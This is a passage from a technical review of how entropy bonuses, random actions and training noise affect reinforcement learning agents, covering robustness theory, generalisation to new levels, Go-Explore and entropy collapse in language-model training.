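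π\*(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, with Z = Σₐ exp(Q(a)/α).

Rearranging gives Q(a) = α log π\*(a) + α log Z. Substituting this into the objective for any policy π gives

Σₐ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π) = α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π\*).

The KL divergence measures how far π is from π\*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so π\* is the best policy. It is called the *soft-optimal* policy, and α log Z is the state's *soft value*.

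If two actions differ in value by 0.1, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(0.1/α) to 1:

| Temperature α | Odds | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |

The policy depends only on the ratio of the value difference between actions to the temperature α, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten. An entropy coefficient of 0.01 may therefore have a large effect in one game and a negligible effect in another.

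### Entropy and a smoother objective

An entropy bonus may help simply because it makes a good policy easier to find. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018), using a five-by-five grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They calculated the gradient exactly, so sampling noise could not affect the results. About 25% of the training runs still ended with a policy that went to the smaller reward, but none did when they added an entropy bonus and gradually reduced it.

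They then made small random changes to the parameters of one of the poor policies. Without entropy, none of these changes improved the score. An agent that nearly always goes to the smaller reward hardly ever visits the rest of the grid, so changing its behavior there makes almost no difference. With an entropy bonus or a more random policy, many of the changes improved the score, and in this sense entropy made the objective smoother.

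Ahmed and colleagues also trained simulated robots whose actions came from a Gaussian distribution, and set its standard deviation σ directly instead of using an entropy bonus. On Hopper and Walker, the more random policies learned faster and ended with between two and eight times the reward of policies trained at σ = 0.1. Training at σ = 1 also worked best with a learning rate ten times as high. On HalfCheetah, final rewards were similar at all levels of randomness. Each setting had only five runs, which the researchers acknowledge limits their statistical power.

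They switched the noise off when they evaluated the policies, so the gains came from training with randomness, not from acting randomly. But they measured return only in the environments where the agents had trained. In CoinRun, the baseline agent already solved 99.2% of its training levels, so easier optimisation can't explain much of the result by raising the training score. It could matter only by leading the agent to a different one of the many policies that solve those levels.

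### Whether noise aligns training with the test

Song, Du and Jackson (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization*, looked for such an effect in the direction of each update. They compared the gradient on the training levels with the gradient on the test levels, using the cosine similarity

(∇R_train · ∇R_test) / (‖∇R_train‖ ‖∇R_test‖).

At a value of 1, both gradients point the same way, so a small update that improves the score on the training levels also improves it on the test levels. At 0, such an update doesn't improve the test score.

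In their first, artificial environment, a fixed neural network generated the dynamics, and the seed set only the starting state. Random actions and sticky actions both increased the similarity and lowered the test loss. On CoinRun, replacing 10% of actions with random ones also increased the similarity and improved performance on new levels. The CoinRun experiment is the stronger evidence, because the test in the artificial environment involved only new starting states.

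These results show that aligned gradients and better test scores occur together, but not that one causes the other. In one experiment with artificial rewards, gradient similarity fell steadily as the rewards became more complex, but test scores didn't follow the same pattern. The paper is also inconsistent. Its main text associates a steady fall in similarity during training with worse test scores, while its appendix associates a steady fall with better scores than a fall interrupted by sudden jumps.

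Song and colleagues also offer a mathematical link between random actions and entropy. In an episode of one step, suppose that with probability ε the environment draws a uniformly random action, and the update treats it as the policy's own choice. The random draws then add

ε × E[ r(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) ], with a drawn uniformly,

to the gradient. If all actions earn about the same positive reward, this term pushes the policy towards equal probabilities, much as an entropy bonus does. But the link depends on how the software records the action. If the update uses the action the agent requested, the reward from a random draw tells it nothing about that request, and the term averages out to zero.

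Song and colleagues warn that noise interacts with other settings. On CoinRun, it narrowed the ranges of batch sizes and discount factors that worked well, but in RandomMazes it improved results at higher discount factors. Noise left the size of the network's weights roughly unchanged, whereas batch normalisation altered it. An experimenter who adds noise without retuning the other settings could therefore conclude that it does harm. This might also explain why Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining noise with other regularisers.

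### Protection against changed rewards

The best-known theoretical case for entropy comes from Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. They imagine an adversary that sees the agent's policy and then changes the rewards or the dynamics, within limits, to minimize the agent's return. A policy is robust if its return in this worst case is still high.

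Their first theorem is about rewards. It assumes that the rewards are finite and that the policy gives every action some probability. The adversary can replace the reward r with r̃ if

log Σₐ exp(r(s, a) − r̃(s, a)),

added up over an episode and averaged over episodes, stays below a limit. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy, with α = 1, then also has the best worst-case return.

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with a choice between two actions worth 2 and 1. Suppose the limit is log 2, which the original rewards just satisfy. The adversary can then choose any rewards for which exp(2 − r̃₁) + exp(1 − r̃₂) is at most 2. The results are:

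| Policy | Expected reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always the better action | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Soft-optimal, 73% and 27% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Even split | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Against the first policy, the adversary lowers the reward of the better action and offsets this by raising the reward of the action the agent hardly ever takes. Against the soft-optimal policy, it does the most damage by making both actions worth 1.62. The soft-optimal policy therefore earns 0.27 points less than the first policy under the original rewards, but 0.31 more in the worst case.

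The theorem doesn't establish whether this adversary resembles anything the agent will face. Eysenbach and Levine showed in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) that for any set of possible rewards, some reward function makes the maximum-entropy policy the most robust one. But the function they use is log π\*(a|s), where π\* is the robust policy, so constructing it requires already knowing that policy.

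### Protection against changed dynamics

The second theorem is closer to the question of new levels, because a new level can change where an action leads. It has these conditions:

- Every reward is positive.
- The entropy of the next state is finite for every state and action.
- The agent trains on a "pessimistic" reward, r̄ = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a), where T is the length of the episode.

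If they hold, the worst case over a set of altered dynamics p̃ satisfies

min J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp(J(π; p, r̄) + log T).

A high score on the pessimistic reward thus guarantees a minimum score on the real one. The set contains dynamics for which

Σₜ log Σ p(s′|sₜ, a) / p̃(s′|sₜ, a)

is on average below a limit, with the inner sum taken over actions and next states. When the actions are discrete, the limit is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over an episode, so a more random policy has a guarantee against larger changes.

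This guarantee is hard to apply to mazes or CoinRun. Both give a reward of 0 on most steps, which violates the first condition. A new wall can also block a move that always worked before. Then p̃ is 0 where p is 1, so the ratio is infinite and the new level falls outside the set. Eysenbach and Levine distinguish their worst-case problem from generalisation, which concerns average performance in new environments. They also stress that maximum-entropy training is robust only with respect to a different reward from the one the agent trains on.

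In one of their experiments, SAC and TD3, a similar algorithm without an entropy term, learned to push a puck to a goal with a robot arm. TD3 nearly always used the same route, whereas SAC used many. When the researchers then placed an obstacle in the way, TD3 almost always hit it, but SAC often got around it. In another experiment, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the worst way to move the hole. Both kinds of policy succeeded almost every time after small shifts. When the hole moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and neither worked after larger shifts.

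When the researchers moved the puck after 20 steps, only the policy trained with the largest entropy coefficient coped with large displacements. Policies trained with a large coefficient also did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness when the robots' masses changed.

Adding Gaussian noise to an ordinary policy was not an adequate substitute for a maximum-entropy policy. In a navigation task with penalized areas near the start, the maximum-entropy policy acted precisely until it was past those areas, then more randomly, and it often found its way around a new obstacle. The noisy policy also got around the obstacle, but only by entering the penalized areas.

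Entropy may also protect against errors in what the agent observes. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) added Gaussian noise to the observations of agents controlling chaotic systems. Their paper, *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, reports a relationship between entropy regularisation and robustness to that noise. This again tests agents on a disturbed version of a familiar task rather than on a new level.

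### When guessing at random is the best policy

Suppose an agent in a new level faces two doors. One leads to the exit, and the other returns it to where it stood. The agent can't tell which is which and has no memory, so it sees the same situation after every failure. If it always chooses the left door, it escapes in half of all levels and stays stuck in the rest. If it chooses at random each time, with equal probability, its chance of escaping within five tries is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

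The coin toss has no such advantage in training, where an agent can learn which door is right in each level and go straight through it. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the best policy for the training levels can do poorly on new levels, even when both come from the same generator and the agent sees the complete state.

They formalise this as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Here the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, only that the environment is consistent with its training data. Each episode takes place in a single environment, drawn according to the agent's beliefs. If those beliefs are statistically correct, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return in the test. The best policy generally uses memory to learn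 from failed attempts, but the best policy without memory may be random.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. The agent had up to 20 guesses to name the item and lost 1 point for each wrong answer. They trained DQN on 10,000 images and tested it on new ones. When DQN's first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended. Two modified agents did better on new images, though they performed the same as DQN in training. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the remaining labels in order of probability.

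They also derived the best policy without memory, which chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its probability of being right. For example, suppose an agent thinks a picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2, and is right about those odds:

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt", up to 20 guesses | 4.0 |
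| Even chances each time | 1.0 |
| "Shirt" with probability 0.8 each time | 1.0 |
| "Shirt" with probability 2/3 each time | 0.8 |
| "Shirt" first, then "coat" | 0.2 |

The square-root rule gives odds of 2 to 1. An agent with an entropy bonus and a temperature of 1 produces exactly these odds if it values "shirt" 0.69 points above "coat". Ghosh and colleagues prove that the rule and the agent's odds match for one particular set of beliefs, but nothing in ordinary training makes the agent's values reflect how unsure it is. The last row also shows that randomness can only partly replace memory.

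### Randomness where the agent isn't unsure

An entropy bonus makes the policy more random in all the states the agent visits, including those where it knows what to do. Ghosh and colleagues use a tree of left and right turns to show how much this can reduce performance. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right of the bottom row, and the agent returns to the top whenever it misses the goal. The best policy without memory chooses left or right with equal probability at the first turn and then keeps going the same way, so half of its attempts succeed.

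Suppose the agent also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later turn. With 20 turns, each attempt succeeds with a probability of at most 0.5 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 7%. An agent that turns at random everywhere succeeds about once in a million attempts. A deterministic agent can reach only one of the two goals, however often it tries. The best policy is therefore random in one state and deterministic in all the others. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in a deep enough tree, any policy with a minimum amount of entropy in every state does almost as badly as random play.

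Their remedy, LEEP, trains four networks with a penalty for disagreement. It ties the randomness to the agent's uncertainty by making each action's probability proportional to the highest probability any of the networks gives it. If all four networks put all their probability on the same move, the combined policy always makes that move. If two put it all on "left" and two on "right", the combined policy picks each half the time.

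Ghosh and colleagues trained LEEP and PPO, both with an entropy bonus, on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games and tested them on new levels. LEEP scored higher in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in Bigfish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty and a version of LEEP that averaged the four policies both scored between PPO and LEEP, so using several networks explains only part of the gain.

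Keshari's tests of Procgen agents suggest that even ordinary PPO policies can benefit from randomness on new levels. In Heist, the agents averaged 2.88 points on new levels when they sampled actions and 0.45 when they took the most probable one, while random play scored 3.15. One possible reason is that a policy splits a move's probability between equivalent actions, so the most probable single action can belong to a less likely move. Keshari therefore added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. This changed the agent's move on 73% of steps in Heist and 38% in Miner, but the scores stayed below those of random play.

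A more plausible explanation, which Keshari suggests but doesn't test, is that a deterministic policy repeats a failing route where random play would eventually reach the goal, as in the problem with the two doors. This problem doesn't arise in Fruitbot, where always taking the most probable action averaged 25.8 points and sampling actions averaged 22.9. The player there keeps moving forward and can't retry a missed gap, while a random mistake still loses points.

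### When entropy hides the precise action

An entropy bonus can also prevent an agent from learning its training task. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which actions are numbers between −1 and 1. A negative number takes the agent to a good state, and any other number takes it to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 point and all others lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1 point.

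The best policy obviously goes to the good state. But with α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the soft values are

- good state: log(0.2 × e^0.99) ≈ −0.6
- bad state: log(2 × e^−0.99) ≈ −0.3

The bad state scores higher because all its actions are equally bad, so the agent can collect entropy there without losing reward. In the good state, it has to keep its actions within a tenth of the range. SAC learned to choose the bad state and PPO the good one.

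The mistake depends on α, the weight on entropy, because the good state has the higher soft value when α is below roughly 0.86. It also depends on counting future entropy. An entropy bonus like PPO's doesn't count the entropy available in the bad state towards that state's value, so even at a coefficient of 1, an agent free to choose any distribution of actions would go to the good state about 88% of the time.

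Zhang, Chang and Gao prove that such traps can exist in any task with continuous actions. Between a state and its successors, they insert new states where some actions continue as before and others lead to a dead end. By adjusting the share of actions that lead to the dead end and the reward there, they can give the maximum-entropy policy any behaviour in the original state without changing the policy with the highest return. The theorem does not establish how often real tasks contain such traps.

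Their experiments compare SAC with PPO on six simulated control tasks. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. It learned to fly the drone in a simplified simulation but failed in a realistic one, where PPO succeeded. SAC did better on Hopper, on balancing a two-link arm and on finding a way around a wall. On Hopper, entropy led the agent to lean forward, a risky move that looked worse at that stage of training but later led to higher rewards.

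All these results are returns in the training environment, and SAC and PPO differ in more than their treatment of entropy. Zhang, Chang and Gao therefore also trained a second value network on SAC's own data, without the entropy term. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave the path, SAC's values were higher for continuing off it, while the second network's were higher for steering back. When they changed SAC to use the second network wherever the two sets of values differed strongly, it mostly corrected its mistakes with the vehicle and the drone. They don't propose this as a practical algorithm, because comparing the values across all possible actions is unrealistic in high dimensions.

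## Whether training should be as noisy as the test

An agent that will face noise in use, such as a robot with imprecise sensors, can train under the same noise or in a cleaner environment. One reason to match the noise is that no policy learned elsewhere can beat the best policy for the noisy task. But noise also makes learning harder, so an agent that trains under it may end up further from that best policy than one that trains in a cleaner environment. Each approach has done better in some experiments.

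### The Indoor-Training Effect

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, report that agents trained without added noise can do better in a noisy test than agents trained with the same noise as the test. They compare this to a tennis player who learns the basic strokes indoors, without wind, and then plays better outdoors.

They rebuilt PacMan, Pong and Breakout from scratch as small grid games, so that a program could list every state and calculate the probability of every transition. They then added Gaussian noise δ to these probabilities:

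T_δ(s′|s, a) = (|S| × T(s′|s, a) + δ(s, a, s′)) / (|S| + Σ δ),

where |S| is the number of states and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The noise lets the game jump to states that no legal move leads to. About half the draws of δ are negative. If the program replaces negative probabilities with zero, a jump happens on about 4% of moves at the lower noise level (a standard deviation of 0.1) and on 17% at the higher one (0.5).

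The study covers 60 variants (33 of PacMan, 18 of Pong and nine of Breakout), which differ in layout, noise and the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle. The agents learned a table of Q-values with Q-learning or Sarsa and explored with epsilon-greedy or the Boltzmann rule. They trained for 1,000 episodes, and each result is an average over 500 agents. Even the version without added noise was somewhat random, since the ghosts moved unpredictably.

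On the hardest PacMan layout, agents trained without added noise did better than agents trained with it. This held at both noise levels, with both algorithms and both exploration rules. The agents trained without noise also did better on other PacMan layouts, and at least as well in Pong and Breakout. But Bono and colleagues report only that training without noise did better in "several cases", without a count or an average margin. They show learning curves and give p-values below 0.001. With 500 agents per average, even a very small difference can produce a p-value that low, so the p-values don't show how large the effect is. In some variants, the agents trained with noise did better.

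The effect also appeared when the researchers changed how the game's characters behaved instead of adding Gaussian noise. Agents trained with randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. The margin in Pong was smaller, and the paper describes that experiment inconsistently. In the main text, agents train against a random paddle and then face one that follows the ball, but the figure captions reverse the two paddles.

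### Why training without noise can be enough

Bono and colleagues attribute the effect to what the agents explore. They calculated the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two agents had visited. On average, this share was higher in variants where agents trained with noise did better. Training without noise therefore seems to work when the agent still encounters the situations it will face in the test.

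Their correlations don't fit this explanation. They define the reward gap as the noise-free-trained agent's reward minus the other agent's, and report that it rises with the proportion of unshared pairs (a correlation of 0.43 in PacMan and 0.26 in Pong). By that definition, training without noise worked comparatively better the more the exploration differed. They may have subtracted the rewards in the opposite order.

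Similar exploration could explain why the agents trained without noise did no worse, but not why they did better. The type of noise may explain that. A jump that is equally likely to lead anywhere, whatever the agent does, adds the same amount to the value of every action. It changes the best policy mainly by making distant rewards count for less, since a jump may happen before the agent reaches them. With a discount factor of 0.9 and jumps on 4% of moves, the agent should act roughly as if the discount factor were 0.9 × 0.96, or 0.86. An agent trained without the noise therefore learns nearly the best policy for the noisy test, and from less noisy data.

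The agent trained under noise also has to learn from misleading accidents. Suppose it correctly values a move at 20 points because the move eats a food pellet, but this time the game jumps to a state where a ghost kills PacMan, a loss of 200 points. If we ignore later rewards, the study's learning rate of 0.05 lowers the estimate to 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × (−200) = 9. It then takes about 47 ordinary visits to bring the estimate back above 19. If this is the reason for the effect, longer training with a gradually falling learning rate should shrink it.

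In a supplement, Bono and colleagues repeated the comparison with DQN, only on PacMan, and reported consistent results. They trained for 10,000 episodes and averaged over 50 agents, but still list deep reinforcement learning as an open question. Even the DQN experiments used games small enough for a program to list every state. The layout also stayed the same between training and test, so none of these results concern new levels.

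### Robots with noisy sensors and motors

Matching the noise worked better in some of the experiments by Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on five simulated control tasks and considered four kinds of disturbance:

- **Observation noise** alters the sensor readings at every step.
- **Action noise** alters the motor commands at every step.
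- **Environment noise** changes physical properties, such as the wind, at every step.
- **New domains** have different physical properties, such as a heavier robot, that stay fixed for the whole episode.

Their most detailed results are for Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. Without noise, the training return averaged 3,129. At a noise strength of 0.2, it fell to 1,424 with observation noise, 2,695 with action noise and 2,445 with varied domains. With environment noise it was 3,261, about the same as without any noise.

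The table gives test returns for agents trained without noise (before the arrow) and with that kind of noise at a strength of 0.2 (after the arrow). Each figure is an average over 12 training runs with 20 test episodes each.

| Disturbance | No noise in the test | Test strength 0.2 | Test strength 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 3,724 → 3,683 | 2,522 → 3,036 | 938 → 1,304 |
| Action noise | 3,679 → 3,597 | 2,096 → 3,044 | 920 → 1,952 |
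| Environment noise | 3,756 → 3,762 | 3,134 → 3,225 | 2,529 → 2,660 |
| New domains | 3,725 → 3,418 | 3,229 → 2,985 | 2,462 → 2,468 |

Training with action noise raised the return by 45% when the test noise had the same strength, and more than doubled it when the test noise was twice as strong. Observation noise helped less, and there was no clear benefit for environment noise or new domains. Agents trained with observation or action noise lost very little when tested without noise, so their low training returns mostly reflect harder conditions rather than a worse policy.

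A walking robot can probably prepare for unsteady motors, for example by walking more cautiously, but PacMan can do little to prepare for a jump to a random state. This may be why matching the noise helped with the robot but not in the grid games.

Results on the other tasks were more mixed. The next table combines the returns from tests at several noise strengths into one score, the area under the curve of return against noise strength. The arrow again goes from the score of agents trained without the disturbance to the score of agents trained with it.

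| Task | Observation noise in training and test | Varied domains in training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 966 → 1,456 | 2,114 → 2,233 |
| Hopper | 593 → 582 | 1,640 → 1,940 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,030 → 1,787 | 1,871 → 3,748 |
| Pendulum | 130 → 54 | 942 → 999 |
| Double pendulum | 923 → 161 | 7,014 → 8,174 |

On the two pendulum tasks, agents trained with observation noise did worse than agents trained without it, even when tested with that noise. Balancing a pole depends on small differences in its angle, which noisy readings may hide. Zhao and colleagues warn that noise can make learning fail. Training on varied domains, by contrast, improved the average score on new domains in all five tasks, though only slightly on Walker2d.

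Even where training with the test's noise helped, an entropy bonus sometimes prepared agents better. On Walker2d, agents trained with an entropy bonus but no observation noise scored 2,443 when tested with that noise, compared with 1,456 for agents trained with it. On HalfCheetah, the noise-trained agents did better, scoring 1,787 against 1,382.

### Go-Explore adds the noise afterwards

An experimenter can also leave the noise out at first and add it later. Go-Explore, a family of algorithms described in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), does this for Atari games with very rare rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent has to make a long series of correct moves before it earns anything, and random exploration tends to fail before then.

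The first phase searches a deterministic game and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a saved game state, with a preference for those it has rarely visited.
2. Load that state into the emulator.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the search moves in a consistent direction.
4. Save any new states together with the actions that led to them. If a state is already known, keep the better path.

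States whose images look the same after heavy shrinking count as one state. This phase trains no neural network and, like the Brute, produces only a fixed list of actions.

The second phase, called *robustification*, trains a network with sticky actions switched on. The network starts near the end of a recorded path and learns to finish the game from there. As it succeeds, the starting point moves back towards the beginning. The researchers gave the network ten recorded paths per game.

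The table shows six of the 11 games. The recorded paths come from the deterministic game, and the scores for the trained policy and the previous best algorithm come from tests with sticky actions.

| Game | Average human | Previous best | Recorded paths | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
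| Centipede | 12,017 | 10,166 | 613,815 | 1,422,628 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

The trained policies beat the average human on all 11 games and, despite sticky actions, outscored the recorded paths on seven. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that the second phase is better at fine improvements and can learn from the best of the ten paths. When they also gave the search phase the character's position, the room and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys held, the trained policies averaged 102,571 points on Pitfall and 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human record was 1.2 million.

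An earlier version of Go-Explore shows how much the noise in the second phase matters. In *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) first trained their networks with a random number of no-ops at the start as the only noise. After readers asked about sticky actions, they tested the same networks with sticky actions, then repeated the second phase with sticky actions during training.

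| Game and information used in the search | No-ops in training and test | No-ops in training, sticky actions in test | Sticky actions in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, image only | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, extra information | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, extra information | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

The article reverses the scores of 19,540 and 72,543. This is probably a mistake, because it would mean that the image-only networks scored twice as much with sticky actions as without them.

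Training with sticky actions recovered most of the lost points in two of the three cases and more than half in the third. The networks may also have trained for different lengths of time. But the drop in score was large enough to show that a policy trained to handle random starts does not necessarily handle noise throughout the game.

### Whether a benchmark should require noise during training

The 2018 results started a dispute over whether Go-Explore had solved the same problem as its competitors. Lehman and colleagues argued that for many tasks only the final policy has to handle noise. Most training happens in simulators, which engineers can make deterministic and reset to any saved state. If the aim is a robot that reliably finds survivors after a disaster, it doesn't matter whether its training began without noise.

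They accepted that this doesn't apply to a system that learns directly in the real world, where it can't switch off the noise or return to an exact earlier state. They proposed separate benchmarks, one with noise only in the test and one with noise in both training and test. They hadn't yet tried Go-Explore on the second, where an algorithm called Random Network Distillation held the record.

A search without noise can also find the wrong path, because the best path in a deterministic game may be a poor choice once actions can go wrong, as with the short route beside the cliff. The path may even depend on a lucky series of events that no policy can repeat reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say it wasn't a major obstacle in their experiments.

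Their later *policy-based* version trains with sticky actions throughout. It trains a network to return to an earlier state instead of loading a saved copy, and rewards the network for reaching each stage of the recorded path. With the extra information, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, more than the earlier algorithms and the average human. The two-phase version scored about 18 times as much on Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much on Pitfall. Noise alone can't account for this difference, because the policy-based version also didn't use saved states, and its scores were still rising when training ended.

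### Mixing clean and noisy training

Noise can also affect only part of the training at any one time. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to serve simulated customers. In the noisy version, customers gave vague or contradictory requests, and software tools returned errors or incomplete answers. The table gives the average scores of one small model, Qwen3-8B, on food-delivery tasks.

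| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Clean and noisy attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Clean and noisy attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Training with noise in every attempt produced a worse model than training without noise, even when the test was noisy. The best method started with clean attempts and never added noise to more than half of the attempts. It increased the noise only when the success rate in noisy attempts was within five percentage points of the rate in clean ones. When updating the model, it compared noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts at the same task, so the model got no credit just for easier conditions. The comparison of training methods covers one type of task, but the best method also beat noise-free training on the other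 five types and with a larger model.

*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from matching the training noise to the test noise for agents that learn by writing notes for later tasks. On spreadsheet tasks with distracting instructions, agents that had learned with such instructions scored 71.25%, compared with 77.50% for agents that had learned without them. When the distracting material was in the files, the scores were 70.00% and 78.75%. Agents without any notes scored higher in both cases, at 83.75% and 82.50% respectively.

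This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the agents' networks never changed and the comparison covers one method on one benchmark. Yu and colleagues point out that a mistake can stay in the notes and affect later tasks. In one of their examples, an agent misread rows that were already filled in and overwrote the formula for the total.

### Testing with and without the noise

Comparing agents can be misleading if each is tested only in the conditions it trained in. On Walker2d, when both groups took both tests, agents trained with action noise scored 82 points lower than agents trained without it in the test without noise, but 948 points higher in the test with noise. If each group had taken only the test that matched its training, the scores would have been 3,044 with noise and 3,679 without, and training with noise would have appeared to lower performance by 635 points.

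Training returns are an even worse guide to test scores. Zhao and colleagues compared seven versions of PPO across five tasks and four disturbances. In 18 of the 20 combinations of task and disturbance, versions with higher training returns tended to have lower test scores, though with only seven versions, each correlation is unreliable on its own. On Walker2d, the test score also began to fall as training continued.

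The strength of the noise matters too. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of agents that learn together, reports one experiment with noise of scale 0.05 only in training and another with noise of scale 0.02 only in the test. Because the scales differ, the results can't show which kind of mismatch does more harm. Testing at several strengths, as Zhao and colleagues did, shows what happens when the real noise is stronger than expected.

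Experimenters also need to avoid choosing a policy because of a lucky score in a noisy test. Ecoffet and colleagues tested saved versions of each network on 100 episodes, picked the best, then tested it again on 1,000 new episodes and counted only the second score.

Adding noise to the test can't replace testing on new levels, because agents that have memorised their training levels can pass a noisy test, as in the 2018 maze experiments. A full comparison would train agents with and without noise, then test both groups on training levels and new levels, each with and without noise. The scores on new levels without noise would show whether noisy training improved generalisation or only taught the agents to cope with noise.

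## Whether the same holds for language models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a language model settle too early on one way of answering, and added randomness can delay this. But a plain entropy bonus often harms long answers, so newer methods apply randomness more selectively. It is less clear whether randomness helps with new kinds of task, because most studies test only new problems of a familiar kind.

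### Tokens as actions and prompts as levels

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the transitions as deterministic, because each new token is added to the end of the text. The reward often comes only at the end, when a program checks the answer.

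A prompt takes the place of a level. It stays fixed while the model answers, and a model that has memorised the answers to its training prompts will fail on new ones. The methods for adding randomness have these rough counterparts:

| In games | In language models |
|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | A higher sampling temperature |
| Entropy bonus over a few moves | Entropy bonus over the whole vocabulary |
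| Random starts | Varied prompts, or partial solutions for the model to finish |
| Sticky actions | Software tools that sometimes fail |

The *sampling temperature* τ works like the temperature in Boltzmann exploration, except that it divides the network's score for each token instead of an action's value. Two tokens with odds of 9 to 1 at τ = 1 have odds of 3 to 1 at τ = 2. Epsilon-greedy would work badly here, because a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary would nearly always be nonsense. Even at ε = 0.005, a 1,000-token answer would contain about five such tokens.

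Starting from a partial solution resembles the second phase of Go-Explore, which begins near the end of a recorded path. Sticky actions have no close counterpart, since repeating a token would only spoil the text. The nearest equivalent is randomness in the model's environment, such as a search tool that sometimes returns an error.

### Why a group of equal scores gives no learning signal

Many language models train with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no critic. The model answers each prompt several times, and GRPO compares the answers with one another. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) gives the advantage as

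A = (r − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group),

and every token in an answer shares the same value. If two of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, no reward differs from the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight are wrong.

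If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the share of groups without a signal is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸:

| Chance that one answer is right | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

If the model gives the same answer to each prompt 99% of the time, its eight answers usually all earn the same reward, and only about 40 prompts in a batch of 512 still affect the model. This does little harm if the model has mastered the problems. It is harmful when the model gives the same wrong answer all eight times, because equal rewards don't push it toward any other answer.

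### Entropy collapse

That case becomes more common after *entropy collapse*, a steep fall in the policy's entropy that leaves most of the probability on a few tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and finds that confidence matches accuracy less closely in models with a more severe collapse.

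Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple relationship between a model's entropy H and its score R:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

The constants a and b depend on the experiment. With a = 20 and b = 70, for example, the score would be 37 at an entropy of 0.5 and 48 at an entropy of 0.1, and it could never pass 50. On this account, reward rises as entropy falls, so the model stops improving when little entropy is left.

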